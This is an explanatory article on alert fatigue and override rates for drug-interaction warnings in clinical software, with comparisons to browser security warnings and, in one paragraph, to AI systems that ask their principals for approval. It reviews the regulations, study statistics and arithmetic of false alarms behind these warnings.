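# Alert Fatigue and Override Rates: What Ignored Warnings Show About Forced Friction in Decisions

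## How a forced warning works, from trigger to override

Alert fatigue is a loss of attention to warnings, including important ones, that occurs when people receive too many warnings or too many irrelevant ones. Researchers have studied it most closely in medicine, where software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions as they write them. This software is a type of *clinical decision support*, which gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient while they work. Web browsers also warn people who are about to open a dangerous site, and some AI systems ask permission before they send messages, spend money or change files for someone. People can usually go ahead despite these warnings. Doing so is called an *override*, and the *override rate* is the share of warnings that people override.

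*Decision friction* is any step that slows a decision down, such as a box that a doctor has to dismiss before a prescription goes through. It becomes *mandated friction* when an employer, a designer or a law imposes the step and the person deciding cannot simply switch it off. For example, a drug-interaction warning that a hospital shows every prescriber is mandated friction, but a reminder that a doctor sets herself to check a patient's kidney function is not.

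### One order, step by step

Suppose a hospital doctor chooses trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic sold as Bactrim and Septra, to treat an infection in a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin. The antibiotic slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so warfarin builds up and the patient may bleed. Drug reference tables list many interactions, and most matter much less than this one. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that it is among the very few that research has shown to matter.

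The doctor enters the order through computerized provider order entry (CPOE), the part of the electronic record where clinicians order drugs, tests and scans. Before the order takes effect, the software checks the new drug against the patient's active medication list. Kareo's *Drug-Drug Interaction (DDI) Alert*, a manual page from a vendor of record software for medical practices, describes this check, which runs on each new prescription and brings up a message with a severity level if it finds a match. The software looks up each pair of drugs in a table, so if the patient already takes ten medicines, it looks up ten pairs for an eleventh. Warfarin with this antibiotic is in the table, so a warning appears.

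The doctor can now cancel the order and choose another antibiotic, or change the plan, for instance by lowering the warfarin dose and ordering extra blood tests. She can also override the warning and let the order stand.

An override is not always a mistake. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year in its hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with certain patients who have HIV. A basic look-up can't account for such reasons because it uses only the two drug names. A *false alarm* is a warning that appears when the doctor doesn't need to change anything. For example, if the patient stopped taking warfarin last month and nobody removed it from the list, the doctor gets a warning about a danger that no longer exists.

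The same look-up can also miss a real danger. A clarification to the federal rule on these checks, ONC's *§170.315(a)(4) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE*, limits the expected checks to structured data (entries in coded fields). A free-text note that the patient "takes warfarin from another clinic" therefore need not trigger a warning. The rule also doesn't require a check when someone merely updates the medication list. If a nurse adds the warfarin to the list an hour after the doctor has ordered the antibiotic, the software can comply without showing a warning.

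### Four points at which design enters

Most systems grade drug interactions by severity and let the buyer set the threshold for a warning. Kareo uses three grades and reserves the top one for effects that may cause death, hospitalization, permanent injury or a failed treatment. NextGen's settings page *Minimum Interaction Level Types* shows that a practice can also limit which warnings its users may suppress, with separate levels for contraindicated, severe and moderate interactions. An administrator can move such a threshold by one grade in a few seconds, which changes what every doctor using the system sees.

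The prescriber is the obvious person to receive a warning, but not the only possible one. WorldVistA's help page *Local Order Checking* covers VistA, the record system that the US Department of Veterans Affairs built. The order checks it lists include duplicate orders, drugs that are risky for patients over 64 and significant drug interactions. They are off by default, and each site can turn them on for individuals or teams. At Penn Medicine, when a prescriber ordered both drugs in the warfarin pair, a pharmacist phoned them, and the two worked out whether to change the order.

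Warnings differ in how much they interrupt. A person can ignore a *passive warning*, such as a line of red text beside the antibiotic on the order screen, without doing anything. An *interruptive warning* halts the task until the person responds. For example, a box covers the screen, and the doctor cannot sign the order until she clicks on something. Even if the two warnings use the same words, the doctor can finish the order without noticing the passive one.

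Interruptive warnings differ in how much effort it takes to override them. With a *soft stop*, the person can override the warning alone, sometimes after giving a reason. The doctor clicks "continue" or picks "will monitor" from a menu, and the antibiotic order goes to the pharmacy. A *hard stop* is a block that the person cannot pass alone, so the antibiotic order does not go through while warfarin is on the list. A *nearly hard stop* falls between the two and can be overridden only with an extra step, such as a call to a pharmacist. Penn Medicine describes this step as deliberately inconvenient, and Strom and his colleagues tested such a design in a randomized trial with this pair of drugs.

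Depending on how these choices combine, the same entry in a drug interaction table can produce a line of text for the doctor, a phone call from the pharmacist or a locked order form. These warnings differ in how likely anyone is to notice the danger, how much time they take, and what happens to a patient who needs both drugs. Debates about whether "alerts work" can easily overlook these differences. The effect on the patient matters most with hard stops, because one that appears in error can delay treatment, whereas a mistaken soft stop takes only a click to dismiss.

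In the hospital case, the doctor makes the decision and the software comments on it. These roles are reversed when an AI system acts for someone. The person gives an instruction, and the system carries it out, perhaps pausing before a risky step. The person an AI system acts for and takes instructions from is its *principal*. If a manager tells an AI system to book flights for her team, she is the principal, and the message asking her to approve the payment corresponds to the doctor's warning box. The designer of that message faces the same four choices, from the rule that triggers it to the effort required to approve the payment.

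### Why US clinicians cannot easily opt out

Federal rules on drug-interaction checks apply to the software a doctor uses and the money her employer receives, but they do not require her to read anything.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets the criteria that record software must meet to earn a federal certificate. One criterion, reproduced in ONC's *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (2024), covers the warning in the warfarin example. During order entry, before the order takes effect, the system must automatically alert the user to conflicts between drugs, and between a drug and an allergy, based on the patient's recorded medicines and allergies. Meeting the criterion is not especially hard. The revision history in HHS's *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks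 for CPOE* (2016) shows that developers have declared for themselves that their products comply since September 2017.

The money came through a program, known as "meaningful use," that paid clinicians and hospitals to adopt certified records. Its conditions applied to individual prescribers as well as vendors. Clinicians had to attest that they had kept the checks enabled for the whole reporting period, with no exclusions, according to *Drug Interaction Checks* (2014), a guide from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs federal health insurance. CMS's *Clinical Decision Support* (2016) excused only those who wrote fewer than 100 medication orders in the period. AHCCCS, Arizona's Medicaid agency, was still telling applicants for the 2021 program year that they had to enable the checks.

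In *Take Meaningful Use Action* (2011), the vendor Practice Fusion told customers that its record system came with the checks turned on, and that they could turn all of them off but would not qualify for the federal payment if they did. A doctor who found the warnings useless therefore had a financial reason to leave them on.

National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that providers who treat Medicare patients must still use certified technology to take part in the program that raises their payments and spares them reductions. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) cites survey data in which 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system in 2024.

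The requirement also remained in place after a round of deregulation. In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven more, arguing that many no longer drove adoption of the functions they covered. The list in ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* does not include the interaction checks. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published in October 2026, removed only 14 criteria and left 39 unchanged. It deleted a mention of interaction checking from a separate criterion on decision support, but National Law Review notes that the revised criterion still supports such checks.

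The rules leave a considerable amount to others. The certification text requires that the severity level of drug-drug warnings be adjustable, but only by identified users or system administrators. A hospital may therefore turn off the milder warnings for everyone, but its prescribers in general have no right to do so for themselves. The measures for clinicians covered only whether the checks were on and set no minimum severity level. Practice Fusion advised its customers to have the checks enabled for "mild, moderate and/or severe" interactions, which suggests that the company thought one level was enough.

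The federal text is even looser about the form of the warning. ONC's clarification sets no technical standard for the checks and lets developers decide how to show the warning, in line with what customers prefer. The preamble to the July 2010 rule, which ONC's *Test Procedure for §170.314(a)(2) Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks* (2012) quotes, deliberately left it "entirely up to" developers to come up with designs that were easy to use and prevented errors. The criterion does not mention reasons for an override, blocks or second signatures, so a line of text beside the order would seem to satisfy it as well as a locked screen.

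So the federal government settled the first of the four design points only in outline and left most of the other three open. It required that a warning exist, but not that the warning be right most of the time, and it set no limit on how many a doctor might receive in a day. Developers, hospitals and the firms that compile drug tables filled in the rest. An override rate from one hospital therefore partly reflects that hospital's settings and should not be read as the effect of the federal mandate itself. Laws that require clinicians to look something up, such as a patient's opioid history, put the duty directly on the clinician and raise different problems.

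### Why drug alerts and browser warnings are so well documented

Most attempts to make people think twice, such as a colleague asking "are you sure?", go unrecorded. Software that displays a warning can also record the time, the content and the button the person pressed. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, used electronic records from a network of health centers in and around New York City. The records held the alerts that clinicians received from January 2010 to June 2013 and the response to each one, so the study could cover more than a million alerts without an observer in any consulting room. The paper partly attributes the routine combination of prescribing and alerts in record systems to the meaningful-use program, which therefore helped to produce the data as well as the alerts. Browser makers can also count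 warnings and the clicks that follow, using data from users whose browsers report it.

The result is a large body of evidence on how people behave when they have to deal with a warning before they act. It covers both trained professionals who face the same system every working day and members of the public who see a warning now and then. A log entry shows only that a box appeared and that someone clicked. In the warfarin case, the doctor's click on "continue" looks the same whether she weighed the risk of bleeding and judged the infection more dangerous or dismissed the box out of habit. The main question is whether forcing people to see a warning improves their decisions.

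## What override rates measure and what they miss

A hospital can compute its override rate from its logs without reviewing patient charts, and much of the research on drug alerts starts with that rate. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a later review by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, covered 34 studies of drug-interaction alerts alone and found a range of 55% to 98%. Twenty-two of those studies came from the United States, and the range was similar in the others, from Asia and Europe.

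Two papers have pooled override rates for drug-drug interaction alerts across studies. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), still an unreviewed preprint in early 2026, reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled rate of 79.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 73.0% to 86.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto and colleagues, 2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%, with an interval of 85% to 95%.

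Neither average predicts the override rate at a particular hospital well. Felisberto and colleagues reported an I² of 100%. I² is the share of the variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than chance, so the 16 studies were measuring different underlying rates. The individual rates in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

The average override rate also depends on whether each study or each alert counts equally. In Villa Zapata and colleagues' table, the average is 81% if each of the 29 studies with a reported rate counts once, and 90% if each alert does. The studies in the table range from 85 alerts to about 3.1 million, and the largest, from ten US sites, accounts for roughly three quarters of all the alerts listed.

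Researchers also disagree about what to count. Two studies in the same table, published in 2013 and 2015, each cover 24,849 alerts from two Massachusetts sites over 36 months. The matching figures suggest that both used the same alerts, but one reported that clinicians overrode 60% of them and the other reported 55%.

A much larger gap of this kind probably explains one of the lowest override rates in the literature. Poly, Islam and Li, in *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, studied a product called MedGuard at a teaching hospital in Taipei in January 2021 and reported that doctors overrode only 38.7% of 1,409 alerts. These alerts concerned a drug and a diagnosis rather than two drugs, so the rate is only loosely comparable with rates for drug interaction alerts. All three authors also list an affiliation with AESOP Technology,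 the company whose website the paper gives for MedGuard. The breakdown by department lists 643 alerts as "accepted", but doctors changed the drug after only 72 of them and left it as it was after the other 571. (A further 221 alerts appear neither as accepted nor as overridden.) MedGuard's alerts therefore led to a recorded change of drug about 5% of the time, which is close to the result for systems with override rates above 90%.

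### How reviewers judge an override

A logged override can be a sound decision, as when the doctor in the warfarin case clicks "continue" and then arranges extra blood tests. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons prescribers give for overriding an alert, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that such reasons are of little use for telling whether the prescriber had alert fatigue.

Someone has to read the charts to separate sound overrides from mistakes. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and described the usual procedure. A group of physicians, pharmacists and nurses first writes criteria for each type of alert, using published guidelines and their own experience. Reviewers then check prescribers' reasons for overriding alerts against the charts, for instance by looking at kidney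 function or at whether the patient has taken the same two drugs before without trouble. If the reason meets the criteria, the override counts as appropriate. Otherwise, reviewers judge it a mistake and call it an *inappropriate override*.

Reviewers within a study tend to agree. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. These scores suggest that the reviewers worked carefully, but they are weaker evidence that the criteria were sound, because people who apply the same rules to the same charts ought to agree, and a panel at another hospital might have written different rules.

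Results differ widely between studies and between types of alert. The ranges that Poly and colleagues collected for five types are as follows.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

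Overrides of allergy alerts are the most likely to be judged appropriate. Many patients with a recorded allergy have taken the drug before without a reaction, or their allergy record is wrong. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate varies from almost none to almost all. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a similarly wide range for inappropriate overrides, from 3.2% to over 90% across studies.

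Some of that spread comes from small or unusual samples. The 0% in the table is from an intensive care study for which Villa Zapata and colleagues list just 15 overridden interaction alerts. Slight and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, used a much larger set, three years of alerts from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, drew eight overrides at random from each, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. That figure may not hold for clinicians who override less often. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage, and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells.

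Sampling can't be the whole explanation, though. Nanji and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Slight's, studied outpatient prescribing over the same three years and judged only 12% of interaction overrides appropriate. The gap between 12% and 68% is hard to attribute to the doctors alone.

The share of overrides that are inappropriate can also change with the mix of alerts, even if doctors behave the same way. Suppose doctors at a hospital override 100 alerts in a week, 10 of them mistakenly. The hospital then switches off 80 trivial alerts that everyone rightly ignored. Doctors now override 20 alerts a week, still 10 of them mistakenly, so the inappropriate share rises from 10% to 50% even though the hospital has arguably improved its system. A high rate of inappropriate overrides can therefore reflect either careless prescribing or a well-pruned set of alerts.

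A high rate of inappropriate overrides can also result from strict reviewers. In the MedGuard study, two of the researchers wrote the criteria, reviewed 500 overrides and judged 489 of them inappropriate. One published example is a 69-year-old man with a narrowed carotid artery whose doctor prescribed amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug. He may well have had high blood pressure that nobody had entered as a diagnosis, in which case the error was in his record.

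Despite these problems, reviewers' judgments do seem to track harm. Villa Zapata and colleagues cite a study in which adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' 2020 review looked at adverse events, and the review lists all five as finding more of them with inappropriate overrides. Patients whose doctors override unwisely may differ in other ways, so the overrides may not explain the whole gap. Even if they caused every adverse event that followed them, more than nine in ten inappropriate overrides did no detectable harm.

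### Two hospitals with the same override rate

Suppose two hospitals each show doctors 1,000 alerts in a month, of which 50 are warranted. The *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts shown that are warranted, is 5% at each hospital. Doctors at each hospital accept 100 alerts and override 900. The accepted alerts include 45 of the 50 warranted ones at Hospital A and 10 of the 50 at Hospital B.

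| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Warranted alerts accepted | 45 of 50 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Warranted alerts overridden | 5 | 40 |
| False alarms accepted | 55 | 90 |
| Overrides that were mistakes | 0.6% | 4.4% |
| Responses of either kind that were right | 94% | 87% |

Hospital A's system works well. Its doctors catch nine in ten dangers, though they also make 55 unnecessary changes. Hospital B has the same override rate, but its doctors miss four in five dangers, and most of the changes they make are unnecessary.

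A chart review of overrides helps less than one might expect. Reviewers at Hospital B would find more than 95% of the overrides appropriate, because nearly all of them were responses to false alarms, and might reasonably conclude that the staff were doing well. The failure shows up in the share of warranted alerts that doctors accepted, which was 20% at Hospital B and 90% at the other hospital. Calculating this share requires judging the accepted alerts as well as the overridden ones, and Poly and colleagues' 2020 review covers only the overridden ones. The hospital figures are invented, and published studies usually report a much higher share of inappropriate overrides than the 4.4% here, but the arithmetic applies wherever false alarms heavily outnumber real ones.

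Neither hospital's log would include dangerous orders that triggered no alert, so the logs cannot be used to calculate the system's *sensitivity*, the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert.

An alert that doctors override nearly every time may still be useful to some of them, so the override rate is an imperfect guide to which alerts to remove. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked staff at a Dutch university hospital about switching such alerts off and found that doing so for everyone was problematic, because physicians differed in what they knew about drugs and departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients. An alert that a heart specialist always dismisses may be new information to a surgeon, and a single override rate for the whole hospital averages their responses.

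### Why alert fatigue is hard to measure

Alert fatigue could easily explain Hospital B's overrides, but so could badly worded alerts or doctors being wrong about which drug combinations are dangerous. Telling these causes apart requires a test for alert fatigue, and the field has not agreed on one.

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues set out to collect the tests that researchers use for alert fatigue. They searched for systematic reviews of alerts aimed at physicians, assuming that each review would have to state how it decided whether fatigue was present. Of the 22 reviews they included, only one did, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue (Kane-Gill and colleagues, 2017). Ray and colleagues then widened their search to any measure related to alerts. Twelve of the 22 reviews reported how many alerts appeared,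 ten reported override rates, and three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

The lack of a test has practical consequences, which Ray and colleagues illustrate with an earlier study of outpatient alerts. They argue that if doctors were simply worn out by alerts, override rates should be similar for every type of alert, with the most mistakes on the most relevant type. In the study, override rates varied a good deal by type, and interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. Ray and colleagues suggest that doctors may instead have underestimated interactions in particular, through misjudgment or because the alerts were poorly designed. If so, the usual cure for fatigue, showing fewer and more specific alerts, might help less than stating the severity of the interaction more clearly, and it could remove warnings that patients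 needed.

The argument is plausible but not conclusive. Fatigue doesn't necessarily make override rates the same for every type of alert, since a tired doctor might still stop for an allergy alert out of habit or fear of a lawsuit. The example shows more convincingly that two different problems can produce the same log.

Some researchers define fatigue as a decline in a physician's response to a type of alert after repeated exposure to it. Légat and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, quote a definition of this kind and describe a study of two large academic medical centers in which overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The rise is consistent with fatigue, but it would also occur if the alerts had become less relevant and doctors had judged each one exactly as before. The study did not report how many of the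 overrides were appropriate. A 2003 study in Villa Zapata and colleagues' table had already put the override rate for interaction alerts at 95%, which leaves little room for a further decline in response.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue by tracking how often clinicians respond to alerts appropriately. Investigators would first classify each response, whether an acceptance or an override, as appropriate or not for that patient, preferably by explicit criteria. They would then establish a baseline rate of appropriate responses and follow the rate over time, allowing for other influences such as a heavier winter workload. A statistically significant and sustained fall from the baseline would indicate alert fatigue, and the size of the fall would measure its extent. Ray and colleagues call the proposal hypothetical and suggest validating it by checking whether the falls coincide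 with a heavier alert load or less relevant alerts, and with signs of mental overload, distrust or desensitization in the staff.

The proposal improves on the override rate because a doctor who rightly dismisses a false alarm no longer counts against the system. But it can still obscure a decline in how doctors respond to warranted alerts. If Hospital A deteriorated over a year until it resembled Hospital B, its rate of appropriate responses would fall only from 94% to 87%, and ordinary variation between months could hide the drop. The share of warranted alerts that doctors accepted would fall from 90% to 20%, so investigators would see the change much sooner if they applied the measure to warranted alerts alone.

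A baseline is also hard to find. The federal payment program gave many US clinicians a reason to keep interaction checks on throughout the 2010s, so a hospital that started today would probably be measuring doctors who were already fatigued. Newly hired staff or a new type of alert might provide a cleaner baseline. Someone would also have to keep reading charts throughout the measurement, which may be why researchers have so often settled for the override rate.

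### Whether warnings improve care

The more direct approach is to compare what happens to patients with and without the warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell et al., 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear at the point of prescribing. In 58 of them (84.1%), the alerts improved prescribing. Alerts can do this even when doctors override most of them. If doctors change one in ten flagged orders because of the alert, the override rate is 90%, but some patients still get a safer prescription.

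There is some reason to doubt the 84.1% figure, however. Only 13 of the 69 studies were randomized trials, and eight of those (62%) found a benefit. The other 56 compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, or tracked it over time, and 50 of those (89%) found a benefit. Before-and-after studies can mistake the effects of other changes, such as a new guideline or the end of the flu season, for the effect of the alert, and only 12 of the 56 accounted for the time of year. The trials had problems too, since only two of the 13 reported concealing in advance which group each participant would join. Hospitals may also be more likely to publish successes, and none of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined included a statistical check for that bias.

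The benefit also depended on the type of alert. Where Bell and colleagues could isolate one type, prescribing improved in nine of 11 studies of alerts about laboratory results, eight of nine studies of alerts about the hospital's list of preferred drugs, and five of 10 studies of drug-interaction alerts, the most studied type in the override literature.

Only eleven of the studies followed patients beyond the prescription. Seven of those reported better outcomes, including shorter hospital stays, fewer falls and less kidney damage, and two found no significant difference. In another, infections after surgery became more common, although the researchers considered the level acceptable. The last, the trial of a nearly hard stop for warfarin and Bactrim, ended early because the block delayed treatment that some patients needed.

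In *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) reviewed only interaction checking, and included only randomized trials or prospective studies with a control group. Their search covered 1990 to the end of 2024 and found eight studies, with 43,413 patients in all.

The alerts did change prescribing. The odds of the desired change were about twice as high with alerts as without (odds ratio 2.08, confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). If 20% of doctors would have made the change unprompted, that ratio implies that about 34% would make it with an alert. The lower end of the interval is almost no effect.

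Holbrook and colleagues found no significant benefit to patients from that change. The odds ratio for the harmful interactions that the alerts were meant to prevent was 0.86, with a confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.34. That interval is too wide to show that alerts do nothing, because it is compatible with cutting the odds of harm by almost half and with raising them by a third. Deaths were rare in both groups, 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, and the difference could be due to chance. One study reported a hospital stay three hours shorter, which Holbrook and colleagues thought might not matter. They conclude that the evidence continues to suggest no major benefit for patients, and they count the time that alerts take from clinicians as a drawback.

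A better set of alerts might do more. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a news item from an American association of nursing leaders, describes a randomized trial in nine intensive care units, published in *The Lancet* in January 2024. When the software warned only about drug interactions that pose a high risk in intensive care, patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. The trial is encouraging for hospitals willing to prune their alerts, but it does not show how intensive care would fare with no interaction alerts.

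Even if patients benefited, the benefit would be hard to detect. Hospital A's doctors accept 35 more warranted alerts per 1,000 than Hospital B's. If inappropriate overrides caused the entire gap between 9.4% and 4.3% in adverse events, every 100 of them would lead to about five extra adverse events. Hospital A would then have roughly two fewer adverse events per 1,000 alerts shown, even though its system works well and Hospital B's fails badly. The difference would be smaller still in a trial comparing two ordinary systems. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed any clinical outcomes, so pooling more of the existing research would probably do little to narrow the range.

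## Why warning systems produce so many false alarms

In the example of the two hospitals, only 5% of the alerts that doctors saw were warranted. Simple arithmetic shows that this percentage will be low for almost any system that looks for a rare danger, even a fairly accurate one.

### How a rare danger produces mostly false alarms

Positive predictive value (PPV) depends on how common real danger is (p), how often the system catches it (s, the sensitivity) and how often the system warns about a safe case (f, the false-alarm rate).

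Suppose doctors enter 10,000 orders, of which 1% are dangerous. The software catches 90% of the dangerous orders but also warns about 10% of the safe ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 dangerous orders and 990 of the 9,900 safe ones. Doctors see 1,080 warnings, of which 90, or about 8%, are warranted. In general:

PPV = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of all orders that are dangerous and trigger a warning, and the denominator is the share that trigger a warning for any reason. The table changes one number at a time from this starting point.

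| Danger (p) | Caught (s) | False-alarm rate (f) | PPV | False alarms per warranted warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.9% | 111 |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% | 2.1 |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% | 9.9 |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% | 1.1 |

Catching every dangerous order raises the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are warranted, only from 8% to 9%, because so few dangerous orders are left to catch. Reducing false alarms raises it much more. But if 1% of orders are dangerous, false alarms outnumber warranted warnings once the software wrongly flags more than about one safe order in 110.

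Designers can also raise p by checking only cases where danger is more likely. PharmaCheck, a screening tool for hospital pharmacists, uses 20 rules for high-risk situations. In *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck*, it produced 447 alerts in 132 days in one internal medicine department, and pharmacists intervened after 90 of them. If the alerts that led to an intervention are counted as warranted, the PPV was about 20%. That is good compared with the figures in the table, but four in five alerts still led to no intervention.

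A warning system that catches more real dangers often warns about more safe cases too. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, a 2026 review, describes this as a signal detection problem. Suppose a hospital handles 10,000 orders, 100 of them dangerous, and lowers its severity threshold so that the software catches 99% of dangerous orders instead of 90% but warns about 20% of safe ones instead of 10%. Doctors get nine more warranted warnings and 990 more false alarms, and the share of warnings that are warranted falls to just under 5%.

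### When a warning is worth showing

A low PPV doesn't by itself make a warning useless. A warning is worth showing if

PPV × h × H > c

where h is the chance that the reader heeds a warranted warning, H is the harm that heeding it avoids, and c is the cost of the reader's attention. H and c have to be in the same unit, such as time or money.

Suppose 8.3% of warnings are warranted, doctors heed one in ten of those, and each warning takes 10 seconds to read and dismiss. Doctors then spend 20 minutes on 120 warnings to prevent one harm. A serious bleed is much worse than 20 lost minutes, so a warning about bleeding from warfarin could be worth showing even if doctors ignored it nine times out of ten, but a warning about mild nausea probably would not be.

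However, that calculation leaves out the harm that could result when doctors heed false alarms, which outnumber warranted warnings 11 to 1 in this example. If doctors heed both equally often, they make 11 needless changes for each harm they prevent, and some of those changes may leave a patient on a less effective drug.

Trivial warnings also cause alert fatigue, so an administrator who counts only the time spent dismissing them could badly underestimate their harm. In an invented example, a doctor sees 20 serious warnings a week, of which 8.3% are warranted, and heeds 30% of the warranted ones. The hospital then adds 80 trivial warnings a week. Dismissing them takes her about 13 minutes, but she now heeds only 10% of the warranted serious warnings. If heeding one saves the equivalent of 10 hours, her reduced attention loses the equivalent of more than three hours a week.

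The rule also suggests the right threshold depends on who reads the warnings. *Development and retrospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system*, a study of another tool for pharmacists, accepts alerts with a low PPV for particularly risky situations if pharmacists have time to put them in context. In those situations H is large, and the work of handling false alarms falls to someone whose job includes checking.

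### Herley's argument that ignoring advice can be rational

Security experts often complain that users ignore warnings and choose weak passwords. Herley (2009), a Microsoft researcher, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users are right to reject much of the advice they get. He held that advice does more harm than good unless the burden of following it is less than Δp·H, where Δp is the reduction in a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim.

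If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up, users lose an average of six minutes a year. Advice that prevented every such attack would be worth following only if it took less than about one second a day.

Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users each year fell victim to phishing, in which a fake site tricks people into handing over passwords. At 10 hours per victim, the average loss per user is 2.22 minutes a year. Users who spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, about 164 times the average time lost to phishing. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact inputs, since each victim would have to lose more than 1,600 hours before the inspections saved time overall.

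This calculation is about daily vigilance, though, and a warning that appears only when something looks wrong takes much less time. If such warnings stopped phishing entirely, a budget of 2.22 minutes a year would allow 13 of them at 10 seconds each.

Browsers show a certificate warning when they can't verify a site's identity. Herley estimated that approximately 100% of these warnings were false alarms. He found that phishing sites almost never used certificates, so they almost never triggered the warning. Nearly all the warnings came from legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or didn't match the site's name. He knew of no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone, but he thought attackers avoided certificates partly to avoid triggering the warning. A warning that deters attacks can therefore produce almost nothing but false alarms, and its log would not show the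 attacks it prevented.

It is less clear that users had weighed the effort of following warnings against the risk of ignoring them. Herley acknowledged that for most attacks nobody knew how many people fell victim, so users can't have known either. Someone who dismissed every warning out of impatience would have behaved the same way as someone who had weighed the effort and risk. He also wrote that much security advice is beneficial and that his paper should not encourage anyone to ignore it.

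The argument applies only partly to doctors. An internet user who ignores advice mostly risks her own time and money, though Herley noted that US banks generally refunded stolen funds. A doctor who dismisses an alert saves her own time, but the patient bears the risk. She could therefore dismiss more alerts than the rule allows, even if she acted rationally in her own interest.

### Why designers warn more often than the rule allows

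Designers have the opposite incentive. People may blame them if a dangerous order goes through without a warning, while a needless warning wastes the reader's time. For a designer who loses none of that time, c is effectively zero, and any warning with some chance of preventing harm seems worth showing. Herley thought security experts commonly applied this standard and also judged advice by its worst case, which exaggerates the average harm by a factor of 1/p, or about 270 for phishing.

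In medicine, fear of lawsuits strengthens this incentive. In *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), RAND researchers Ridgely and Greenberg reported that lawyers were telling software vendors they could be sued for leaving out a drug interaction. Vendors responded with what Ridgely and Greenberg called massively over-inclusive warnings. Some vendors' contracts also barred hospitals from changing the severity levels, or shifted the legal risk to hospitals that did. Federal certification now requires that administrators be able to adjust severity, but a hospital may still hesitate to do so if it would bear the blame.

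Lawsuits over drug interactions seem to be rare. Ridgely and Greenberg searched a national database of verdicts and settlements for drug interactions and got 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against doctors over an interaction. A search of the same database for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. They also found that no court had yet applied product liability standards to computer software.

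These figures suggest that vendors exaggerated the danger, but Ridgely and Greenberg did not know how complete the databases were, and claims over missing warnings might be rare because vendors leave so few warnings out. A single case can also have a large influence. In the 1980s a patient named Libby Zion died in a New York hospital, and her family's lawsuit alleged a drug interaction. The case set no legal precedent, but the controversy led to limits on trainee doctors' working hours.

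Over-warning may also create legal risks. Ridgely and Greenberg noted that a plaintiff could call a system defective because its real warnings were lost among useless ones, and they thought it unclear whether vendors faced more risk from warning too much or too little. Doctors are in a worse position, because they cannot attend to every alert but the software records each one they ignore. In two Louisiana cases, courts found that doctors had fallen short of the standard of care by not considering warnings in a printed drug reference. A warning on the doctor's own screen would probably be stronger evidence.

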